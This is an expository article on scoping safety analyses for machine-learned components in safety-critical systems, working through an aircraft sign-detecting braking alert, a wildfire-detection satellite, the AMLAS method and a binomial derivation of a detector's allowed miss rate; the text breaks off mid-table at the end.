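# Scope of safety analysis for learned components in safety-critical decision systems

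## What a learned component is and what its safety analysis must settle

A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. The term covers the fitted model and the processing that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. Cars use learned components to find pedestrians and traffic lights, hospitals use them to read medical images, and aviation researchers are trying them on runway signs. A wrong output in any of these uses can injure someone. In a safety analysis, engineers work out how that could happen, how likely and how severe it would be, and what must be true of each part of the system for the risk to stay acceptable.

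"Safety" has a narrow meaning in this work. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) limits the word to physical harm to people, property and the environment. It excludes privacy, fairness and purely digital systems such as chatbots, while acknowledging that harm can occur there too.

### From sensor to action

Most of these systems work in the same sequence of stages. Sensors measure the surroundings. Perception turns the measurements into a description of which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Planning uses that description to choose an action, and control turns the choice into commands for brakes, steering or an alarm. Learned components can be used at almost any stage after the sensors.

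| Stage | Self-driving car | Aircraft emergency braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras and other sensors, such as lidar | One forward-facing video camera |
| Perception | Eight computer vision components, normally learned; modules that merge their outputs and locate the car, sometimes learned | Image preparation, a learned sign detector, and a rule that confirms a detection |
| Planning | Route and local path planners, learned or conventional | A conventional controller that chooses between alert and braking |
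| Action | Control module, learned or conventional | Warning to the crew, or a signal to the brakes |

The car in the table follows a typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce. The aircraft system comes from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which adapts it from earlier work. The system mainly warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft that they are approaching a no-entry sign. Its detector is a deep neural network, a layered mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are adjustable values set during training. The network classifies each camera image as showing a sign or no sign. A post-processing step then collects twelve successive results and confirms the sign only if enough of them are positive. Pai calls the network alone the model, and the network with its pre- and post-processing the component. The distinction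 matters because the component can still confirm a sign that the model misses in one image.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the design calls for detection from at most 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in that time, and braking at the maximum rate takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over one second, to gather the twelve reports.

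Some designs shorten the chain by using one network to map camera images straight to driving actions. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts these with systems that build an explicit description of the scene. With a single network, an analyst loses the convenient check of comparing that description with the real scene.

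### Hazard, risk and severity

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft taxiing past a no-entry sign with no alert. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so it covers both rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, and frequent but less severe harms, such as a car crash. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and consider a system safe when its risk is below that level. The tolerable level has to come from discussion with companies, regulators and the public, because engineers cannot calculate it alone, and it differs between contexts such as commercial and military flights.

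A hazard belongs to the whole system, so its severity depends on what surrounds the network. In Pai's example, the pilot still looks out for signs, and the alert is only a backup in case the crew is distracted. The assessment therefore rates loss of the alert as minor, which in aviation means roughly a slight reduction in safety margins or slightly more work for the crew. Aviation guidance calls a hazard a "failure condition" and allows a minor one a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

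A component's severity rating depends on how it is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions of a system that perform the same sign-reading task, and assigns each a design assurance level, a grade of required rigour that rises from D to A. A version that only informs a pilot who keeps full control gets D. One that triggers cockpit alerts or automatic braking gets C, and one that supports fully autonomous taxiing gets B or A, depending on the aircraft. The two papers rate alerts differently, since Pai's minor rating corresponds to level D, while *Runway Sign Classifier* puts alerts in the same class as automatic braking. An analyst therefore cannot safely reuse a severity rating from a similar system without checking who or what else was supposed to catch the error.

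The rating is one product of a longer process, which the National Academies set out in eight steps. Engineers identify the hazards and their causes (hazard analysis), then estimate their likelihood and consequences (risk assessment). They devise a mitigation for each risk and write safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. They then design and build the system to those requirements, verify that it meets them, and validate that it is the right system for its purpose. Maintenance and monitoring continue after release, and documentation supports certification where the law or the industry requires it.

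### Why ordinary software assurance fits poorly

Hardware requirements can include a failure probability because parts break at rates that can be estimated. Engineers can divide a system's limit on that probability among its parts and check the sum with a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures produce the hazard. Software does not wear out, and its errors are development mistakes that were there from the start. Pai notes that aviation's software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities. The guidelines instead call for a disciplined process for finding and correcting development errors, applied more rigorously where the effects of failure are more severe.

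When somebody has written down what the software should do, reviewers can take a piece of code, ask which requirement it serves, and test it against that requirement. A learned component has no such written requirements. According to the National Academies, its specification is a set of training examples. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat their image datasets as the high-level software requirements. They state in writing that the datasets must contain signs at three named airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day, and from set ranges of distance and camera height. Reviewers can check the images against that list, which restores part of their ability to check a component against written requirements.

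Training examples cannot fully specify how a learned component should behave, because nobody can supply one for every image a camera might deliver. For the remaining inputs, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. Reviewers also cannot trace a single weight among millions to the requirement it serves. A team could follow a rigorous process in full and still produce a network that gives wrong answers on some inputs, and they could not determine how many from the process records.

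Pai accordingly expects regulators to require probability limits for learned components alongside the assurance levels. This may look odd, since a trained network that no longer changes is deterministic: the same image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. Chance enters through the inputs. If X is the set of possible inputs and Pr(x) is the frequency with which input x turns up in use, Pai defines the model's probability of failure as

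P(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x), summed over all x in X,

where w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Take a detector that fails on every foggy image and succeeds on all others. At an airport where 2% of images are foggy its failure probability is 2%, and at one where 20% are foggy it is 20%, with not a single weight altered. A failure rate for a learned component means little, then, without a statement of the conditions in which somebody measured it.

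A leading vision network classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The National Academies use this comparison to illustrate the size of the problem, but it is loose. The benchmark counts errors per photograph, the safety figure concerns a whole system, and some functions, such as Pai's alert, do not need so strict a limit. Even so, the committee's conclusion holds that the rest of the system has to tolerate errors the network will make, for instance by using radar or lidar that still works when the camera-based component fails.

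### Faults and output insufficiencies

A broken camera cable and fog that hides a sign can both cause a missing alert. Engineers call the broken cable a fault because a part has stopped working. The fog causes an output insufficiency, which means the detector's output is wrong even though every part works as built. For learned components, output insufficiencies are more troublesome than faults because inspecting the equipment will reveal nothing to repair.

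Standards for road vehicles treat the two separately. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, and singles out machine learning as a case where such hazards matter. Under this standard, harm starts when a triggering condition, meaning a specific circumstance in the scene, meets a weakness in a component. The weakness may be a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor, or a gap in the specification. The component then produces an output insufficiency, which alone or with others leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.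 UL, a safety certification company, gives an example of a specification gap in which the training data lack some kind of animal and the model does not detect one that appears on the road.

The line between the categories is partly a convention. ISO concedes that these insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, meaning design errors, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a later document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors together; ISO already lists it for revision. Pai, writing for aviation, counts every incorrect response as a failure. Anyone comparing failure rates across the two industries first needs to find out which of these events each figure includes.

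Hardware failures and wrong answers need different safeguards. A spare camera protects against a broken camera, but a second copy of the same network does not protect against a wrong answer, because both copies respond identically to the same image. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore pair two networks of different design, built by different people and trained on images from two different flight simulators, and a monitor blocks the output when the two disagree. This pairing helps only to the extent that the networks err on different images, and fog that hides the sign from the camera hides it from both networks.

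### Two ways of examining a component

In black-box testing, engineers judge a component or a whole system only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. One observed failure proves that it can fail, while a long run without failures raises confidence but doesn't prove that it will handle untested inputs correctly.

In white-box verification, engineers use a network's weights and structure to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as networks grow.

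The choice between formal verification and black-box testing often depends on the network's size. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers can formally verify properties of small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large and must be tested as black boxes. The National Academies took much the same view five years later. They also identified a problem that faster computers would not solve, which is that a proof needs a formal statement of the property, and it is unclear how to state formally that an image contains a car.

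### The four decisions

Any safety analysis of a learned component has to establish where its boundary lies, what the component must achieve, what evidence will count, and who must be convinced.

The analyst must decide where the learned component's boundary lies, which is not obvious even from a block diagram. Pai places the twelve-image confirmation rule inside the component, whereas the earlier description of the same aircraft system placed it in the braking controller. Moving the rule changes what the component has to deliver, although the aircraft behaves the same way. The analysis then relies on assumptions about everything outside the boundary, for example that the camera is working and properly calibrated. The analyst must also define the operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system is meant to work.

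The requirements on a learned component should follow from the hazard. Developers usually report general measures of accuracy, but a high score may be weak evidence of how often the component makes the particular error that leaves a crew without an alert. Pai found that existing aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a valid requirement on a learned component from a permitted hazard probability, or even which measure the requirement should use.

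Besides choosing between tests and proofs, safety analysts must decide which unchecked assumptions are acceptable and what to monitor once the system is running. A test result applies in service only if the test data resemble what the system will encounter there. The National Academies warn that nobody can check some of the necessary assumptions before deployment, including the assumption that the training data varied in every way that will later matter.

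The analysis must settle who has to be convinced, because a development team may accept evidence that a certification authority would reject. In aviation, the authority does not yet have a settled list of requirements. A joint European and American working group started on a standard for machine learning in 2019, and in 2025 Pai still described the industry's guidelines as unfinished. Developers therefore cannot simply show compliance. They have to argue their case, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

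## Setting the boundary of the analysis

Nobody can say whether a neural network is safe by looking at the network alone. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that a safety claim about a learned component holds only relative to the system around it, its role in that system, the environment and the hazards present. A detector that misses one stop sign in a thousand might be tolerable in a car that also has stop signs on its map, and dangerous in a car without one. So the analyst starts from the whole system and works inward, roughly in this order:

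1. Name the hazards of the whole system.
2. Find the functions whose loss or wrong output can cause them.
3. Write safety requirements for the system, and decide which of them fall to the learned component.
4. Draw the component's edge, saying which processing steps and which hardware belong to it.
5. State the operational design domain.
6. List every assumption about the rest of the system and the world, and name whoever must show that it holds.

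Teams usually repeat these steps, because a test late in the project can reveal a condition that nobody considered at the start.

### From the system's hazards to the component's share

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method published by the University of York, covers most of this list. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. The first, safety assurance scoping, sets the boundary, and the other five run from detailed requirements to deployment.

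To begin the scoping stage, a team needs the system's safety requirements, descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component, and a template for the safety argument. The team first decides which system requirements the component must help to meet and lists them as its allocated requirements. It then fills in the template to produce the scoping argument, which forms the top of the component's safety case.

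The system requirements must exist before this analysis begins. Somebody must already have identified the hazards, analysed the risks and decided how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable level of risk from the performance of an existing system, a safety standard, or the judgement of experts and users who know the setting.

To connect a hazard to a component, the analyst needs to identify specific wrong outputs. Paterson and colleagues give several for a car's road-sign detector. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it misjudges a sign's location, the car may obey a sign meant only for traffic leaving the motorway and stop abruptly on the main carriageway. The detector may also confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. These errors have different consequences, so the analyst lists them separately.

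At this stage the allocated requirement is written without reference to machine learning. In one AMLAS example, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement could also apply to a radar or a hand-written program. Leaving out the technology stops developers from choosing a convenient accuracy measure before anyone has worked out which errors are dangerous. The team should also account for redundancy, because the learned component may not need to perform as well if a conventional sensor can catch some of the same errors.

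The scoping argument's main claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. This claim assumes that those requirements are the right ones (assumption A1.1 in the template). Hawkins and colleagues make whoever writes the safety case for the overall system responsible for checking this assumption, rather than the component team. This arrangement is sensible, but in a project with no system-level safety case, nobody is responsible for checking the most important assumption.

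### Three requirements out of four

The ACTIONS satellite project shows how the allocation works. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to the project's planned group of eight small satellites that look for wildfires over Oregon. A neural network on each satellite searches the images for fires. When it finds one, the satellite sends a ground station a short text alert with the place and time, and an authority such as the fire service decides how to respond.

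The network runs on board to save time. A full image is about 20 megabytes and an alert about 5 kilobytes. Sending thirty images would fill an eight-minute pass over the ground station, while sending thirty alerts takes 0.12 seconds.

The system safety assessment identified two hazards and set four requirements.

| Hazard | System safety requirement | Allocated to the learned component? |
|---|---|---|
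| Services miss an emergency | Locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres | Partly |
| Services miss an emergency | Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | No |
| Services miss an emergency | Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures in the area | Partly |
| Services go to a false emergency | Raise false alarms no more often than the existing alert service, on average 52 a month | Partly |

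The result depends on the network, but also on the satellite, its sensors, the ground station and the links between them. For instance, an error in where the satellite is pointing could misplace a fire that the network had outlined perfectly.

The three-hour requirement was allocated to the rest of the system because how soon an alert arrives depends mostly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how long communication takes, and improving the network would change neither. Hawkins and colleagues state that the component does not contribute to meeting this requirement at all, which seems too strong. Missed detections also cause late alerts, because a fire that the network misses on one pass has to wait for a later one. The allocation is still acceptable, since the 95% requirement limits the misses, but the team should record this connection so that whoever calculates the delay includes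 missed detections.

### Where the braking system's component ends

The two published analyses of the aircraft emergency braking system disagree about whether the confirmation rule belongs to the component.

The system is a single chain from the camera to the braking controller. A pre-processing step turns the video into images like those the developers used to train the network. The controller's proximity alert reaches the crew through a separate flight warning system. The chain has no parallel path, so losing any link disables all of it. The system is meant to prevent an aircraft from entering a prohibited area, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction, or straying onto a surface not meant for aircraft, such as a road that crosses its path.

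*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original assessment. According to Pai, it treats the sign detector alone as the learned component. Its architecture has no pre-processing step, and it includes the confirmation rule in the controller as "tracking". Pai adds a pre-processing step and includes both that step and the confirmation rule in the learned component. He argues that the confirmation rule is too closely coupled to sign detection to be separated from it.

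If the rule belongs to the controller, the component delivers an answer about one image, and its developers can test it on individual labelled images. If the rule belongs to the component, the component delivers a confirmed sign, and its developers need image sequences from whole approaches. A missing confirmation counts as a controller failure in the 2024 version and as a component failure in Pai's.

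The boundary also determines who controls the number of positive answers needed for a confirmation. If the controller's programmers raise that number to reduce false alerts, the system can tolerate fewer misses from the detector. The detector itself hasn't changed, and its developers may not hear about the new requirement. Pai's boundary gives the same people control of both quantities, which is a good reason to prefer it here. The drawback is that a simple rule, which ordinary software assurance handles well, becomes part of an item that needs newer methods.

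AMLAS defines a component differently, as the learned model together with the hardware and software of its computing platform. It does not mention pre-processing or post-processing. Two teams could therefore use "the ML component" to mean different things, and the safest remedy is to list the included steps by name.

Pai also found a gap in the earlier fault tree. He says the 2024 assessment treated a missing alert and loss of the alert function as the same event. But the crew may get no alert even when the braking and flight warning systems are working normally, because the detector has failed to recognise the sign. Pai lists this as a separate malfunction. If the tree included only "loss of function", engineers might look for broken equipment and never count the recognition error, which is specific to a learned component.

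### The operational design domain

The wildfire team defined its component's operational design domain as a table of conditions. The domain includes farmland, grassland, temperate rainforest, towns and industrial areas, with any level of cloud, even when it covers more than 80% of an image tile. It excludes desert, sea, night, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

Those exclusions leave gaps in coverage of the system requirements. The three-hour limit runs from the moment a fire starts, but a fire that starts at ten in the evening is outside the component's domain until morning, so another source would have to report it in time. The system's 95% requirement covers all active wildfires that the instrument captures, while the component's version covers only fires above an accepted intensity threshold. Unless everyone agrees that fainter fires do not yet count as active,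 the system is required to detect them but no part of it is assigned to do so.

The domain can include human decisions as well as weather and terrain. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. The predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and the number of beds. A hospital could move such a model outside its domain by changing those criteria, even if the software stayed the same. The domain description for a cancer-screening system would also have to state which X-ray machines and configurations are allowed.

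A list of permitted conditions does not fully define the domain. Pai wants the definition to include abnormal and extreme inputs and to describe how often different inputs occur, because the failure probability depends on the mix. If the domain contains only clean images, a failure on a damaged image is in his view the fault of an inadequate definition, even though it appears to be nobody's concern. The system must then ensure that the network receives only inputs from the defined domain.

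The conditions for the aircraft and those for the network may need separate descriptions. A pilot understands "taxiing in moderate rain", but the phrase gives little information about contrast or the size of a sign in an image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for specifying a domain for the learned component itself. For a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, the process produced a more detailed domain than others published for the same use. The added detail gives reviewers more to check but does not prove that the domain matches real operation.

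In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) call validating operational design domains an open research question. They suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of its domain, but note that the edge may be hard to detect. Alternatively, they suggest designing for a somewhat wider domain than the team expects to need.

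### Assumptions and their owners

The analyst has to make assumptions about everything left outside the boundary. Pai states four such assumptions to keep his example simple. He does not assign them to anyone, so the owners in this table are suggestions.

| Pai's assumption | What it removes from view | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works, is calibrated and stably mounted, and captures the scene faithfully | A dirty lens, a knocked mount, glare that washes out the picture | Camera supplier and the airline's maintenance staff |
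| The scene contains no other sign or object that resembles a no-entry sign | False alerts, and unnecessary braking if the brakes are connected | Component team, through testing |
| Data travel from the camera to the flight warning system uncorrupted and in order | Lost, damaged or shuffled images, and alerts that never arrive | Team that integrates the aircraft's electronics |
| Pre-processing adds nothing unwanted to the images | Distortion from faulty image preparation, and deliberate tampering | Component team |

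Pai's fault tree partly covers the camera assumption. It includes random hardware failures, so a dead camera still counts towards the risk of a missing or false alert. A smear on the lens is harder to place, because the camera has not broken and the network has not failed to recognise a sign in a clear image. The smear may appear in neither the hardware analysis nor the network's tests unless someone gives maintenance staff a cleaning interval and a way to check the picture.

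No supplier can make the assumption about lookalike signs true, because airports mark their runways and taxiways with many signs and the detector has to tell a no-entry sign from the others. Pai makes this assumption, and studies only approaches where a no-entry sign is present, to concentrate on missed signs. He acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic until he adds false positives and wrong classifications. In a real project, the assumption would have to become a requirement with its own tests.

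The assumption about transmission errors is the easiest to hand over because engineers have established ways to deal with them, such as checksums and time stamps. The assumption about pre-processing is odd because Pai has placed pre-processing inside the component, so the component team would be assuming that its own work is correct. This is acceptable in a worked example, and Pai intends to relax the assumption in later work on robustness, but a development team would have to ensure that its pre-processing is correct.

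The analysis also depends on assumptions about the pilot that are not among the four. The stopping calculation allows the pilot three seconds to react, and the minor severity rating depends on the pilot watching for signs. Analysts easily overlook people when they draw a boundary around equipment.

### People inside the boundary

In the braking system, the pilot is the main safeguard and the alert is a backup for moments of distraction. If crews find that the alert nearly always works, some may begin to wait for it, making it the main safeguard. The severity rating would then be wrong, even though neither the aircraft nor its software had changed.

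Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to consider it whenever they reduce a component's requirements because a human provides oversight. For cancer screening, they want the team to record how far an independent clinician scrutinises the output. A clinician who has already seen the software's answer may be less independent and so provide a weaker check.

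People can also trust a system too little. In the wildfire case, Hawkins and colleagues warn that operators who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore genuine ones or turn the system off. The limit on false alarms is a safety requirement both for this reason and because crews sent to false alarms are unavailable to fight actual fires.

Larwood and colleagues offer a way to look for such problems during design. The analyst draws the activities of the human and the machine side by side and marks every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst asks whether the person will use the output as the designer intended and what might be wrong with the output, such as being inaccurate or changing sharply after a small change in the input. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

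The example is an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It is based on an incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. The assistant recommends a sequence that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may accept the sequence without understanding it (misuse) or, after several such experiences, ignore the assistant altogether (disuse). Tracing backwards, the analyst finds two possible causes: data at the edge of the operational design domain, and a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input.

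The method helps a team find interactions worth worrying about, but the example contains no measurements, so the team cannot use it to estimate how often a controller would make either mistake. The remedies can also conflict, since training that persuades controllers to trust the assistant may reduce disuse but increase misuse.

### The case for a wider boundary

Some safety researchers think that safety analysis should start with the whole system rather than its components. Their view draws on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) summarises its central idea, that safety emerges from the interactions and control structures that connect people, technology and the environment. A system can therefore be unsafe even when every component meets its requirements. Leveson and Thomas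 later turned the model into a hazard analysis method called STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis).

An analyst using this approach first defines the losses to prevent, then models the system as layers of control and searches the model for paths to a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that the layers explicitly include management, organisations and regulators. For the braking system, the model might contain the airline that decides when crews may silence an alert, the contractor that remounts cameras, and the airport that replaces its signs. The detector might still pass every test in its specification even if the contractor mounts a camera slightly off-centre, alerts become erratic, and the airline lets crews silence them.

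In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) reach a similar position by examining real AI incidents. They find that the existing technical vocabulary describes a range of the problems, but that explaining more fully why systems and their safety mechanisms fail also requires a social and organisational framing. They present the work as an initial investigation. Dobbe (2025) applies the argument to policy in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a system safety response to the International AI Safety Report.

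The objection is right about what a component scope leaves out, but an analysis with no boundary can never be finished. The airline is influenced by its owners, insurers and regulator, and each of them responds to somebody else. Users of STPA must also decide what to omit, since they stop at the losses they have defined and the control structure they have drawn.

One solution is to nest a component analysis inside a system analysis. York has a second method for this, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which has eight stages and covers the system within its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) combines AMLAS with STPA for naval camera systems,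 and requires stricter assurance as people move from direct control to supervision. In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues likewise assess a learned runway-alignment system at several levels.

Nesting a component's safety analysis inside the system's works only if somebody completes the system's analysis. The wildfire paper details the component's safety case but leaves the system's safety case out of scope. Readers can therefore follow the argument that the network meets its requirements, but the paper doesn't show why those requirements are the right ones.

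A deeper disagreement is about probability. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites Leveson's position that probability is unknowable, while Pai's whole method consists of passing a permitted probability down to the network. Both positions have some merit, because a team can estimate how often an unchanging network misses signs under stated conditions but has much less basis for estimating how often an airline will let crews silence an alert. A reasonable compromise is to use systems analysis to find interactions and assign responsibility for them, and to set numerical limits only for quantities that someone can measure.

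### Signs of a badly drawn scope

The clearest sign of a badly set boundary is an assumption that nobody is responsible for. For each assumption, a reviewer can ask who would have to act if it proved false. The answer must be a named team that knows the assumption exists and has some way to check it; "the airport" or "operations" is too vague.

Another sign is a number taken from a different scope. The wildfire team's limit of 52 false alarms a month comes from the existing alert service, which reports around 5,000 detections a month across the United States, about 52 of them false. The team applied this national count unchanged to a component meant for Oregon. One state will normally have far fewer fires, so the same count permits a much higher proportion of false alarms. A limit of about one false alarm per hundred detections would have suited Oregon better.

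Reviewers should also look for functions outside the analysis that use the same output. Pai explicitly excludes automatic braking, but the confirmation that triggers an alert can also trigger the brakes. If a company adopted his requirements for the alert and later switched on the braking, it would be relying on an analysis in which the worst result of a false confirmation was an unnecessary warning.

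The hardest sign to spot is that two teams have each relied on the other's safeguard and weakened their own. A software team may accept more missed tumours because a clinician reads every scan, while the hospital gives the clinician less time per scan because the software has already read it. Each decision looks reasonable in its own document, so a reviewer has to read both documents together to see the problem.

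## Turning a tolerable accident rate into a requirement on the model

Pai starts from aviation guidance's limit on how often a crew may go without a warning and derives a figure that the people training a sign detector can check on labelled images. The limit comes from a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of a hazardous event per flight hour or per operation. More severe events get lower objectives. The missing alert counts as minor, so its objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

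### The detector's share of the risk

The detector can have only part of that allowance, because a failed camera, controller or warning system can also leave the crew without an alert. The braking system's components work in series, so their failure probabilities roughly add up, and the sum must stay within the total. By Pai's account, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs in their 2024 assessment. They halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because they assumed that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two no-entry signs. Pai uses the halved figure per taxi operation, which works if the aircraft meets one sign on the way out and one on the way in.

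For a four-hour flight, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the limit for the alert as a whole. The assumed number of signs per flight matters a good deal, because on routes with six signs, a detector that exactly met its requirement would miss 1.2 × 10⁻³ signs per flight, three times its share.

Including a neural network in this calculation departs from normal practice, since aviation's recommended method assigns probabilities only to random hardware failures. Pai justifies this by arguing that wrong answers also have a frequency once the mix of inputs is fixed. He adds that a single chain is the most demanding arrangement to start from. In a system with a second, different channel, the analyst could accept a higher failure rate for the detector.

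### From twelve images to one

The component collects twelve results and confirms the sign if at least six are detections, in any order. It therefore fails when seven or more of the twelve are misses. Suppose that every image has the same miss probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin:

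P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. (Two of Pai's printed equations have n − 1 as the last exponent where n − i is meant.)

If the network misses one image in ten (p = 0.1), one particular pattern of seven misses and five hits has probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. The 792 such patterns together contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the cases with eight to twelve misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Under these assumptions, the component misses one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

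Solving the formula for p shows that the failure probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so a detector with a higher miss probability would exceed its budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some room. The developers can now test whether the network finds the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one. Machine learning engineers call this proportion recall.

The limit depends heavily on how many detections the rule requires. The table lists the formula's solutions for Pai's choice, for one detection fewer, and for one more.

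| Detections needed to confirm | Misses that prevent it | Highest miss probability within the budget | Failure probability if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Requiring a seventh detection would push a detector that misses 10% of images to more than twice its budget. Requiring only five would make the budget much easier to meet, but it would then take fewer mistaken detections to raise a false alert. Pai leaves false alerts for later work, so his derivation doesn't show that six is the right compromise between missed and false alerts.

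Dmitriev and colleagues had derived a much looser requirement, a miss probability of up to 0.19. Pai reports that they used the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. It puts no upper limit on the count, so it gives some probability even to thirteen misses in twelve images. It approximates the binomial well when each miss is unlikely, which is hardly true at 0.19. Pai considers their justification weak and says they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise.

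The choice of distribution explains only part of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124, because the 2024 design needed only five detections. The binomial limit for five detections is 0.17. By the same calculation, a detector at 0.19 would fail with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the effective budget. The older requirement is therefore too loose, but by less than a comparison with 0.124 suggests.

Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per group of twelve images, obtained by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by twelve. This allows 2.2 misses per group, but a detector with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would have three or more in about 11% of approaches, even if its misses were independent. The ratio can describe typical behaviour, but a tester who applied it to each approach separately would reject a detector that met every other requirement.

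### How many images a test needs

Nobody can measure the true miss probability, because that would take every image the aircraft will ever see, in the right proportions. Testers measure the miss rate on a sample instead, and need to know how far it could be from the truth. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples. If the probability of an error larger than ε is to be at most δ, the number of samples n must satisfy

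n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The gap between the limit and the requirement is 0.024. Pai allows the measurement to be off by half of that, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ, the probability of a larger error, at 0.001. This requires a sample of 26,393 images. If a detector misses at most 10% of them, its true miss probability is at most 0.112, with 99.9% confidence.

Pai chooses δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. The connection is loose, since δ is the chance of being misled by a test, not how often crews go without an alert. The choice of ε affects the sample size far more. Using the full gap of 0.024 would cut the sample to about 6,600 images, and halving ε again would quadruple it.

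Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so Pai describes its sample size as pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation, which needs fewer samples. For the same precision near a 10% miss rate, it would take roughly 6,800 images. Both calculations still require independent samples from conditions representative of service. Twelve frames filmed within about a second show nearly the same scene, and if they all succeed or fail together, they count as one sample. In that case, 26,393 samples would require 26,393 filmed approaches, but a team that counted every frame would stop after about 2,200.

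### When the misses come together

The same problem affects the requirement itself. The binomial formula treats twelve successive images as twelve independent chances to see the sign, but whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) states that the standard tracking model assumes that detections are independent over time, although detections close together in time are highly correlated. The assumption is still common. For example, the fault tree in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) makes it.

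A detector that misses 10% of images on average can miss far more in some conditions. Suppose the sun shines into the camera on 1% of approaches, and the detector then misses 80% of images (these glare figures are invented for illustration). The overall average is still 10% if the detector misses slightly fewer than 10% of images on the other approaches.

| How the misses occur | Average miss probability | Probability of no confirmation | Compared with the budget |
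|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.1 | 0.00005 | A quarter |
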